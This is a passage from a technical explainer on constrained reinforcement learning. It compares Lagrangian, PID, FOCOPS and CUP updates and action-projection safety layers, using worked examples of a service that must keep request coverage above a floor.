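It looks for the policy that makes this function as large as possible and the price that makes it as small as possible. (Many papers write $\lambda$ for the price. Here $\nu$ plays the same role as in CPO's update.) In practice the method alternates two small steps:

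$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\,(\mathbf{g}-\nu_k\mathbf{a}),\qquad \nu_{k+1}=\max\!\big(0,\;\nu_k+\eta_\nu\,(J^C(\pi_k)-h)\big).$$

The first step updates the policy to increase reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The second raises the multiplier in proportion to the constraint violation, or lowers it in proportion to the slack. Such methods are called primal-dual because, in optimization theory, the policy's parameters are primal variables and the multiplier is a dual variable.

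Suppose declining a request saves 1 unit of effort, the multiplier $\nu$ is the penalty for each unserved request, and at least 90% of requests must be served. The step size $\eta_\nu$ for the multiplier is 0.1. After each update to $\nu$, the agent switches to the best policy for the new value, and it serves when serving and declining are equally good. At $\nu=0$ the best policy serves nobody. The unserved share is then 1 and the limit is 0.1, so $\nu$ rises by $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ per update. The agent serves nobody for 12 updates, until $\nu$ reaches 1.08. The best policy then serves everyone, and $\nu$ falls by 0.01 per update. After nine updates $\nu$ is 0.99, so the agent serves nobody for one update, $\nu$ returns to 1.08, and the cycle repeats.

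Coverage averages exactly 90% over each cycle of ten updates, but no single policy has 90% coverage. Nine of them spend more effort than the floor requires, and the tenth serves nobody. The multiplier is close to its correct value of 1. With an agent that always responds optimally, the Lagrangian per request is $\max(0,1-\nu)+0.1\nu$. Its minimum is 0.1, at $\nu=1$, which equals the saving from declining one request in ten. But at $\nu=1$ every level of coverage is equally good, as with the fixed bonus that exactly matches the effort of a trip, so even the correct multiplier does not single out 90%.

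Average coverage over training approaches the floor slowly. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals 0.1 times the sum of all violations so far, so the average violation after $T$ updates is $10\,\nu_T/T$. With a multiplier near 1, average coverage is 80% after 100 updates and 89% after 1,000.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up this contest between a best-responding learner and a multiplier update for a simulated warehouse. The theory guarantees the constraints only for the average over all the policies from training. Individual policies may violate them as long as others compensate, which the paper calls error cancellation. An operator could meet the guarantee by drawing one of the policies at random each day, but in the example above this would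 mean no service on one day in ten. In the simulations, some of the multipliers kept oscillating, but across 20 runs training regularly produced single policies that met every constraint.

They also propose preventing cancellation by counting violations without giving credit for slack, so that the penalty becomes $\nu\max(0,J^C-h)$. In the example, the multiplier $\nu$ still climbs to 1.08, but the best policy then serves exactly 90% of requests. Declining up to a tenth of requests incurs no penalty, while each further refusal adds a penalty of 1.08 to save 1. The violation is now zero, so the multiplier stops changing. However, the penalty depends on overall coverage and no longer breaks down into a reward for each request, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need.

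### Delay, oscillation and PID control

Nobody gets any service during the first 12 updates, which means 12 days if each update uses one day of requests. A step size of 1 cuts this delay to two updates, but then the multiplier swings between 0.9 and 1.8. Starting the multiplier near 1 would also help, if the operator knew the right value in advance. Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting multiplier of a standard Lagrangian method and found that low values could lead to long violations, while high ones often produced overly cautious policies.

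Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, make a second complaint, that a Lagrangian method applies no penalty until the policy has crossed the boundary. This is true while the price is at zero, as it is at the start of training. It isn't true in general: in the example the price is between 1.00 and 1.08 in every update that serves everyone. Their remedy is a barrier, a penalty that grows as the slack shrinks. With slack $z$, it is $-\tfrac1\tau\log z$ for a constant $\tau$, except very close to the boundary and beyond it, where a straight line takes over. In the example, the best policy under this barrier leaves slack of $1/\tau$, so $\tau=50$ gives a coverage of 92%. The barrier needs no learned price, but the service pays for the permanent margin in effort. (Their method also goes by the abbreviation PCPO, though it has nothing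 to do with projection.)

Coverage can oscillate even if the agent changes it gradually. For example, say coverage $p$ changes by $0.1(\nu-1)$ per update, while the multiplier $\nu$ changes by $0.1(0.9-p)$. When coverage is too low, the multiplier rises, and coverage starts to recover once the multiplier passes 1. When coverage reaches the 90% floor, the multiplier is still above 1, so coverage keeps rising. By the time the multiplier is back at 1, coverage is well above the floor, so the multiplier keeps falling and coverage starts to fall too. These are the equations of a weight on a spring without friction, and one full swing takes about 63 updates. If each update calculates both changes from the current values, every swing is about 37% larger than the last until coverage hits 0 or 100%.

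Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering, where a PID controller combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. They observe that the usual price update is pure integral control, since the price is the running sum of past violations. In its simplest form, the PID price after a violation $e_k$ is

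$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\!\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+I_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\big),\qquad I_k=\max(0,\;I_{k-1}+K_I\,e_k).$$

The proportional term $K_P\,e_k$ damps the oscillation because it responds to the current violation and disappears with it. If the multiplier in the spring example also responds immediately to the current shortfall, with $K_P=2$, coverage crosses 90% at most once and then settles there. The derivative term responds to the trend, so it raises the multiplier while coverage is falling, even before coverage drops below the floor.

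PID control does less for the agent that jumps between extremes, because damping only works if the policy can pass through intermediate levels of coverage. With $K_P=1$ and no derivative term, that agent starts serving after two updates instead of 12. But once it serves everyone, the proportional term turns negative, the multiplier drops, and the agent goes back to serving nobody. It alternates for 24 updates and then falls into the old cycle of nine and one.

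The proportional and derivative terms also cannot prevent the violations needed to learn the multiplier. When service is steady at 90%, both terms are zero, so the integral term alone must supply the multiplier of 1, and it grows only through violations. If it starts from zero with $K_I=0.1$, the net shortfall must add up to ten updates' worth of requests, whatever the proportional and derivative settings. An operator can reduce this total only with a larger $K_I$ or a better starting value.

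Stooke and colleagues report less oscillation and overshoot and better results on a robot-safety benchmark. They also add a way to make the tuning independent of the numerical scales of reward and cost. Other evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID version with an ordinary Lagrangian method and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning.

### FOCOPS: the best unrestricted policy, then the nearest network

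Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from the same problem as CPO but at first ignore the neural network. They ask which action probabilities would be best in each situation if the agent could choose them freely:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\big(h-J^C(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\big]\le\delta .$$

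The situations come from the current policy $\pi_k$, the actions from the new policy $\pi$, and $A_R$ is the reward counterpart of the cost advantage. The reward and cost estimates are linear in the probabilities and the KL limit is convex. If the current policy meets the floor, the Lagrangian therefore has the same optimum as the constrained problem. It also splits into a separate problem for each situation $s$, which is to choose probabilities that add up to 1 and maximize

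$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\Big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier of the trust region, as in CPO, and acts as a price on changing the policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives the solution

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

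where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action's old probability grows or shrinks according to its advantage in reward minus its priced advantage in cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross compare $\lambda$ to a temperature: near zero, the policy puts almost all its weight on the best action, and at high values it barely changes.

If the agent currently serves 92% of requests in a given situation, the temperature is 1, and declining earns 1, then the reward and cost advantages of declining are both $1-0.08=0.92$. Both advantages of serving are $-0.08$. The formula then multiplies the odds of declining, now 0.08 to 0.92, by $e^{1-\nu}$.

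| Price $\nu$ | Factor on the odds of declining | New coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 80.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 87.5% |
| 0.755 | 1.28 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 96.9% |

Unlike the best-responding agent, this one can reach any level of coverage, including exactly 90%. But the multiplier needed to reach 90% depends on where the policy starts. It is about 0.755 if the policy starts at 92%, and it has to be 1 to hold coverage at 90% once it is there.

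The second step fits the network to $\pi^*$ by minimizing the average KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ over the sampled situations. This is the projection in FOCOPS. Its target is the set of policies that the network can represent, whereas PCPO projects onto the set of policies that meet the floor. The gradient in situation $s$ is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s]-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

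$Z(s)$ has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The algorithm can estimate everything else from requests that the current policy has already handled. It then fits the network by ordinary gradient descent, without the Fisher matrix. It skips situations where the policy has already moved more than $\delta$, and stops fitting when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$.

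Finding the exact $\lambda$ and $\nu$ would require $Z(s)$, which is impractical when there are many situations and actions. Zhang, Vuong and Ross therefore fix $\lambda$ by trial (1.5 worked best on their speed-limit tasks) and learn $\nu$. In principle, $\nu$ should move against the slope

$$(1-\gamma)\big(h-J^C(\pi_k)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

They set the second term to zero because it is exactly zero for the current policy, and $\pi^*$ should be close to that policy. This leaves the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update.

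Dropping the second term can reverse the direction of the multiplier's update. In the example with $\nu=0.5$, the first term is $0.10-0.08=0.02$. The second is about 0.045, because the unserved share is about to rise from 8% to 12.5%. The full slope is −0.025, so the multiplier should go up. The simplified slope is +0.02, so FOCOPS lowers the multiplier just before coverage falls below the floor. It corrects the multiplier only after the agent has run the new policy and missed the floor.

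CPO's worst-case bound on violations holds only approximately for FOCOPS, because the bound applies to the exact $\pi^*$ and the algorithm uses a fixed temperature, a multiplier that lags and a network that fits $\pi^*$ imperfectly. The derivation also assumes that the current policy meets the floor. When training started in violation of the constraint in two of the FOCOPS paper's robot tasks, the multiplier rose until the policy complied. A service that starts far below its floor may first get worse. With coverage at 50%, a temperature of 1 and a multiplier of zero, the formula cuts coverage to 27% and keeps cutting it until the multiplier passes 1. Stopping each update at $\delta$ would make these steps smaller but wouldn't reverse them. PCPO would start correcting the violation at the first update.

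### CUP: a reward step and a priced projection

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, keep PCPO's order of a reward step followed by a projection onto the floor. The reward step maximizes the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, $\alpha_k\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}$, averaged over situations. The result is an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$, which may miss the floor. The second step looks for the policy closest to it that satisfies

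$$J^C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\beta_k\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}\;\le\;h .$$

This formula is for the simplest advantage estimate, but CUP uses the generalized advantage estimator, which blends estimates over several steps to reduce noise. The last term on the left is a safety margin that grows with the distance from the current policy. It resembles the error term that CPO leaves out.

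Unlike PCPO, CUP keeps the curved estimate of the floor and never solves the projection exactly. It minimizes

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2},\pi_\theta)+\nu\,\big(\text{estimated cost with margin}-h\big)$$

by gradient descent, and adjusts $\nu$ after each round with the same rule as a Lagrangian method. PCPO's formula contains a multiplier too, but it follows directly from the violation that the reward step is about to cause.

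In the earlier two-parameter example, the policy started with some slack, the reward step overshot the ceiling by 0.07, and PCPO subtracted $0.07\,\mathbf{a}$ to land on the edge. Without the margin, CUP's second step instead subtracts $\nu\,\mathbf{a}$, where $\nu$ is the multiplier learned so far. If $\nu=0$, the violation of 0.07 remains. If $\nu=0.3$, the policy ends with slack of 0.23 and does far more than the floor requires. Only $\nu=0.07$ puts it on the edge. The update rule would also move $\nu$ the wrong way here, because it responds to the current policy, which still has slack. In the experiments of Yang, Ji and colleagues, $\nu$ was active only when the estimated cost exceeded the ceiling.

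Yang, Ji and colleagues prove a weak bound on CUP's violations. Its constant grows with the number of possible situations. With 1,000 situations, $\gamma=0.99$ and the usual setting of the advantage estimator, the constant is about 47 times its counterpart in CPO's bound, and it has no finite limit for continuous situations. The bound also shrinks in proportion to $\beta_k$, which can't be right in general. With $\beta_k=0$ it would rule out any violation, but the constraint would then depend on a plain estimate like CPO's, which can be wrong.

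FOCOPS and CUP therefore combine projection with Lagrangian methods. Each has a projection step, but whether the resulting policy meets the service minimum depends on a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm has to learn from earlier violations.

### Whether the projections keep the original optimum

Belouadah and colleagues object that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the constraint and "do not preserve equivalence with the original constrained optimum". This matters for a service because a method could meet the minimum and still settle on a policy that wastes effort. They offer no derivation and cite *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which evaluates algorithms on constraints that apply at every decision step. Those constraints are stricter than the limits on expected cost in FOCOPS and CUP, so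 poor results there would not by themselves show that the optimum of the expected-cost problem had changed.

FOCOPS training can settle only if the fitting gradient is zero at the current policy. There the first part of the gradient vanishes and the rest is proportional to $\mathbf{g}-\nu\,\mathbf{a}$, so the policy stops changing only where $\mathbf{g}=\nu\,\mathbf{a}$. The multiplier $\nu$ stops changing only if the cost is exactly at its ceiling, or is below it with $\nu=0$. Together these are the standard optimality conditions of the original constrained problem, and they match the condition that Yang and colleagues prove for the KL version of PCPO. In the example, FOCOPS settles at 90% coverage with $\nu=1$ whatever the temperature, which affects only how fast it gets there.

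The objection does apply to single updates. Suppose the ideal policy declines 1% of requests by day and 19% by night, with equal demand, but the network can't tell day from night. The best common rate that meets the floor is 10%. The closest network policy by FOCOPS's measure averages the log-odds of declining and declines only 4.6%, so coverage is 95.4% and the service accepts more requests than it needs to. Later updates can correct this. However, FOCOPS also allows a cap on the multiplier, which can do lasting damage. If the floor requires a higher multiplier than the cap permits, the agent will keep missing the floor. Zhang, Vuong and Ross found that removing the cap reduced performance by only 0.3% on average, so an operator with a firm floor has little reason to keep it.

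The objection is stronger against CUP because of its margin. For small moves, $\sqrt{D_{KL}}$ grows in proportion to the distance, so it does not become negligible near the current policy. A policy exactly at its floor can move only in directions that reduce the estimated cost by enough to cover the margin. It cannot move along the edge, which would raise reward at constant coverage. With $H=I$, a cost gradient of length 1 and $\beta_k=0.5$, the projection returns the policy to where it started whenever $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ point within about 21° of each other. At a true optimum the angle would be zero. If $\mathbf{g}$ also has length 1, CUP can therefore stop at a policy that meets the floor even though moving along the edge would gain up to 0.35 units of reward per unit of movement. The penalty in the reward step has a similar effect where the reward gradient is small. Both gaps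 close if $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ shrink toward zero during training, as Yang, Ji and colleagues assume when they discuss long-run behavior, but they remain if the values are constant.

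## Correcting single actions with a safety layer

A safety layer corrects each proposed action before the agent carries it out, whereas CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP change the policy itself.

### The projection program

Suppose an operator divides a capacity $M$ among $n$ districts, and district $i$ must receive at least $m_i$. If the policy proposes the split $u$, the agent carries out the split $z$ that solves

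$$\min_{z}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-u_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge m_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i=M .$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning the objective is quadratic (here a squared distance) and every constraint is linear. The allowed splits form a convex set, so only one of them is nearest. If some capacity may stay idle, the last condition becomes $\sum_i z_i\le M$.

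In an example with three districts, A, B and C, each has a minimum share of 0.2, and the proposal is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). District C is 0.15 short. Taking this equally from A and B gives (0.625, 0.175, 0.2), which puts B below its minimum. B therefore drops only to 0.2 and the rest comes from A, giving (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), about 0.19 away from the proposal. Taking all 0.15 from A would give (0.55, 0.25, 0.2), which is also allowed but about 0.21 away.

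The program has a solution only if the minimums add up to no more than the capacity, $\sum_i m_i\le M$. Here they add up to 0.6 out of 1. If each minimum were one third, the equal split would be the only solution and the agent would have nothing to decide. Breakdowns and sick leave reduce $M$, so the operator should check the condition for the worst day and decide in advance what to do if it fails.

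An action can also meet today's minimums but make tomorrow's impossible to meet, for example by sending vehicles too far away to return in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats an action as safe only if some later sequence of actions can satisfy every constraint from then on.

### Constraints with an exact formula

The operator can write a minimum share as a formula, so a safety layer can make every executed action meet that minimum, from the first day of training and however bad the policy still is. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) describes such a layer for an industrial robot arm with six joints. The layer enforced 36 limits on the joints and 20 on the distances between the arm and possible obstacles. In 7,000 simulated training episodes with the layer, the arm never collided with anything.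 Without it, the arm learned to reach its target but not to avoid collisions reliably.

The guarantee covers only what the formula specifies, so a district guaranteed 20% of the vehicles may still have many of its calls missed.

Every correction leaves both a proposed and an executed action, so Pham and colleagues also tested which actions the agent should learn from. When it learned only from its proposals, treating the layer as part of the environment, it reached an average reward of 700 after 4,950 episodes, compared with 5,350 without a layer. When it learned only from the executed actions, it never reached 700. The researchers suspect that the corrected actions were too far from anything the policy would have produced, since their algorithm is designed for actions sampled from the policy itself.

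The fastest variant learned first from the proposed actions, with the reward reduced by the size of the violation, and then from the executed actions, with the full reward. It needed 3,250 episodes. Training took 5.8 hours, compared with 7.9 hours without the safety layer, even though the layer added 4 milliseconds to each step of about 60 milliseconds.

### Constraints learned from data

A limit on waiting time has no such formula. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, estimate one from past records. They approximate the next value of the cost as its current value $\bar c(s)$ plus a term that is linear in the action:

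$$c(s,a)\approx\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a .$$

A small neural network computes $g(s)$, which gives the effect of each part of the action on the cost in situation $s$. If the ceiling for a single step is $\xi$, the nearest action that meets it according to the model is

$$z=u-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{g(s)^{\top}u+\bar c(s)-\xi}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\Big)\,g(s) .$$

This is the formula for projecting a point onto one side of a line, with the line estimated from data.

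Suppose the average wait is 9 minutes, the ceiling is 10, and the action is the change in staffing hours at two depots. The model predicts that an extra hour cuts the wait by 1 minute at the north depot and by half a minute at the south depot, so $g=(-1,-0.5)$. The policy proposes to cut 2 hours in the north, $u=(-2,0)$, which would raise the predicted wait to 11 minutes. The safety layer divides the 1-minute excess by $\|g\|^2=1.25$ to get 0.8, then subtracts $0.8g$ from $u$. The corrected action is $(-1.2,\,0.4)$, which brings the predicted wait down to 10 minutes. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If an hour in the north actually cuts the wait by 1.5 minutes, the actual wait will be 10.6 minutes.

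With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues calculate the fraction for each and correct only for the largest. This is exact if no more than one constraint binds at a time, which is reasonable for a robot that has to avoid the nearest obstacle. District minimums often bind together. In the three-district example, a correction for C alone stops at (0.625, 0.175, 0.2) and leaves B below its minimum. Trying every combination of binding constraints would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added district. (Faster exact layers exist for allocation problems.)

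The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded region. With the layer, there were no violations in ten training runs per task. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation even when positions near the boundary were penalized, and this held for all six penalty-zone widths tested.

The layer avoided violations partly because it kept a margin. In the ball tasks, the allowed region ran from 0 to 1, and the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The simulated dynamics were also much more predictable than demand for a service.

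Dalal and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 episodes of random actions. When they instead held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They conclude that the training data need to cover a wide range of actions. An operator's own records may not cover enough of them. If dispatchers have never moved every vehicle out of a district, the model has no data on what happens when someone does.

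### Why checking single steps does not secure an average floor

A safety layer checks each action against a limit for that step, but a minimum on average service sets no such limit. Coverage of 70% in one hour may be acceptable if other hours make up for it, but the layer checks only the current step.

The operator could require 90% at every step, which guarantees an average of at least 90% but takes more effort than necessary. Suppose day and night bring equal numbers of requests, and each request takes 1 unit of effort by day and 3 by night. Declining 10% in both periods saves 0.4 units per pair of day and night requests. Under the average floor, the operator could instead decline 20% at night and none by day, which saves 0.6.

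A one-step check also misses delayed harm, such as the effect of skipped maintenance. Dalal and colleagues limit their method to physical systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough to keep the constrained quantity below its limit.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (2020), first turn the average constraint into a limit on each action. They use a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory for proving that a system stays within bounds. Their method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that meets the floor. In the simplest version, an action is allowed if its cost advantage satisfies

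$$A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\big(h-J^C(\pi_B)\big).$$

The right-hand side spreads the baseline's slack evenly over all steps. If a new policy stays within the limit in every situation, its discounted cost is at most $h$. This follows from Kakade and Langford's identity, by which the increase in discounted cost over the baseline equals the average advantage divided by $1-\gamma$, which is at most the original slack.

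Spreading the slack evenly can keep the agent in an inefficient pattern. If the baseline serves 92% of requests by day and by night, its discounted cost is 8 and the slack is 2, so each action may add 0.02 to the expected cost. Coverage can then fall to 90% in both periods. That uses up the slack, so neither period may lose more service, and the agent never reaches the more efficient pattern of 100% by day and 80% at night. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the allowed set does not always contain the best policy. Choosing the allowance for each situation more carefully would bring that policy into the set, but such an allowance is hard to compute.

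The method also relies on learned estimates of future cost, and Chow and colleagues say it has no provable guarantee when those estimates contain errors. In their simulated robot navigation task, every method they tested, including their own, settled above the ceiling.

### Action aliasing

A layer that enforces the floor perfectly can still make learning harder. In the three-district example, the proposals (0.65, 0.1, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) have the same nearest allowed split, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both lead to the same service and reward, so the agent can't learn from the outcome which proposal was closer to being allowed. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and note that an earlier benchmark of provably safe methods linked it to poorer performance.

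Every proposal that gives A at least 0.4 more than each of B and C ends at this corner. Near (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), small changes to the proposal don't affect the executed split, so the gradient through the layer is zero. The proposal (0.65, 0.1, 0.25) lies on the edge of this zone. Moving 0.01 from A to C changes the executed split, but the reverse move does not.

Away from the corners, only part of the gradient disappears. The safety layer changes both (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.45, 0) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). The agent can still learn how to divide the remainder between A and B, but not that its proposals leave C short. If an untrained policy spread its proposals evenly over all possible splits, 16% would be allowed. For another 48%, the gradient would lose one of the two directions in which a split can vary, and for the remaining 36% it would lose both.

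Aliasing is harmless if (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is the best allowed split. But if (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would be better, an agent that proposes (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) gets no gradient toward that split, so the service meets its minimums but divides the rest badly.

Training without the layer and adding it afterwards avoids aliasing, but the corrected policy is then not guaranteed to be the best allowed one, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Suppose the best split without minimums is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The layer takes 0.05 each from A and B to raise C to 0.2, because that is the shortest move. If cuts in A do far more damage than cuts in B, taking most of the 0.1 from B would be better.

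### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

An operator who trains an agent with the safety layer has to choose whether the layer is part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent's action is the proposal before correction, and the agent learns the effect of the corrections by trial and error. If it is part of the policy, the agent's action is the corrected one, and the algorithm computes gradients through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches in theory and in experiments.

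They prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both. The training updates are also identical for some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, because these algorithms estimate the value of situations rather than single actions.

The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which usually learn from a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each action. With the layer in the environment, a perfect critic would give all aliased proposals the same value, so the gradient across them would be zero. A real critic's errors may leave enough of a gradient for learning to continue. With the layer in the policy, the projection itself causes the zero gradient, which affects every update however accurate the critic is.

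When the layer is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward equal to a weight $w$ times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The squared distance is 0.035 for (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) and 0.015 for (0.65, 0.1, 0.25), so the agent now receives different rewards for the two proposals.

When the layer is in the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing gradient. Earlier work instead added the squared distance to the policy's training objective, but this pulls proposals only as far as the boundary of the allowed set. Markgraf and colleagues propose adding a second critic, the penalty critic, which predicts all future penalties from the proposed action and can guide the policy into the set's interior.

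They tested these variants on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns over seven training runs with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Layer in environment | With penalty | Layer in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
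| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the layer did better in the environment than in the policy on three of the four tasks. With the better of its two remedies, the layer in the policy matched or beat the penalized environment version on every task, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The results for the remedies are the best of four weights, which somewhat overstates how well they work. Small differences mean little because the standard deviations range from about 5 to 23.

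The penalty can make an agent too cautious. In the building task, a weight of 1 reduced the average number of corrections from about 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. A service trained this way might keep more staff in a district than its minimum requires. The operator must again tune a coefficient, as with a fixed bonus for each request served, but a poorly chosen weight only wastes effort. It can't cause a violation, because the layer still corrects every action.

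Of the four tasks, navigation is probably the most similar to keeping service above a minimum. The shortest route passes close to the obstacles, much as an agent that saves effort will tend to keep service right at the minimum. With TD3, the distance loss worked best on navigation. With A2C, every remedy lowered the navigation return, from −19.5 to between −22.0 and −56.1, although the penalty raised the pendulum return from −177 to about −25. If an agent already learns well with an unmodified layer, the operator may do best not to add a remedy.

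### Corrections that preserve the gradient

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a correction that doesn't block the gradient. They trained agents in simulators that supply the gradient of the reward directly, so this gradient has to pass through the safety layer at every step. They prove that projecting a disallowed action always loses the gradient in at least one direction, under a condition that excludes borderline cases such as (0.65, 0.1, 0.25).

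If the action is a single number, losing the gradient in one direction means losing all of it. In the pendulum task, which has one control, two of ten runs with projection got stuck, compared with one of ten without a safety layer. Adding the distance loss reduced the number of stuck runs with projection to one.

Their alternative is the ray mask, a method from earlier work that moves every proposal toward the center of the allowed set. In the three-district example the center is the equal split, and the rule is simply

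$$z_i=0.2+0.4\,u_i .$$

The ray mask turns the two aliased proposals into (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) and (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), so they lead to different outcomes, and the gradient is never zero. However, it also changes proposals that were already allowed. It turns (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the agent has to propose (1, 0, 0) to get (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Walter and colleagues designed a curved version that changes allowed actions less, turning (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into about (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), but its gradient is weak for proposals far outside the allowed set.

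In Walter and colleagues' experiments, no run with the ordinary ray mask got stuck on any of the three tasks. On the quadrotor task, the ray mask's average return was −251, compared with −333 for projection and −157 for training without a layer. But the results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With PPO, a common algorithm that estimates gradients from sampled actions, projection averaged about −2,300 on the building energy task in the seven of ten runs that converged, while the ray mask averaged about −339,000. They attribute the ray mask's result to the weaker gradient along the direction of the correction.

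In their tests, the ray mask also took nearly twice as long to compute as projection, because the program first had to find the center of the allowed set. When the minimum shares are fixed, the center is known in advance, and the one-line formula above needs no solver.

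## Measured approximation error and computing cost

Unlike a safety layer with an exact formula, CPO and PCPO rely on estimates of coverage, which can be wrong because the data come from the old policy. Five other errors add to this:

- Both methods treat cost as linear in the policy's parameters. In the earlier example that started at 50% coverage, PCPO aimed for 90% and reached 83% for this reason alone.
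- They replace the KL divergence with a quadratic formula that is accurate only for small steps.
- The Fisher information matrix $H$ can be ill-conditioned, meaning that some parameter changes affect behavior far more than others. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ then magnifies noise in the directions that hardly affect behavior.
- The cost advantages usually come from a critic, whose predictions of future missed service can be systematically too high or too low.
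- The algorithm sees a finite number of requests, so measured coverage differs from true coverage by chance.

### Sampling error and the price of a margin

Sampling error is the easiest of these errors to calculate in advance. If a service accepts each of $n$ requests independently with probability $p$, the standard error of its measured coverage (the typical distance from the true value) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If true coverage is 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 400 requests and 6 percentage points for 25.

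Floors for small groups are therefore the hardest to check. Suppose a district makes 25 requests between updates. If its true coverage is exactly 90%, it will appear to miss the floor 46% of the time. If its true coverage is only 80%, it will still appear to meet the floor 10% of the time. With 400 requests, a district with 80% coverage would practically never appear to meet the floor, but at 25 requests a day it needs 16 days to reach 400. The actual error is also larger than the formula gives, because real requests are less independent. One breakdown can leave several people unserved.

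Discounting also limits precision. With $\gamma=0.99$ and independent requests, the discounted cost of a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.1, or 2.1 points of coverage, however long the run lasts. This is about as precise as an average over 200 requests, because later requests have almost no weight. The algorithm has to average over many runs to get a more precise estimate.

Sampling error also determines the size of the safety margin needed. To be about 95% confident that true coverage is at least 90%, the operator needs measured coverage of about 92.5% over 400 requests. In the small district, serving all 25 of 25 requests is not enough, because a district with 90% true coverage would do that 7% of the time. The district would have to serve 29 requests in a row to give the operator 95% confidence.

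Raising the target from 90% to 92.5% removes a quarter of the refusals the floor permits. In the earlier example, where a request takes 1 unit of effort by day and 3 by night, the agent can decline 15% of night requests instead of 20%, and its saving falls from 0.6 to 0.45. An agent loses at most a quarter of its saving if it gives up its least valuable refusals first.

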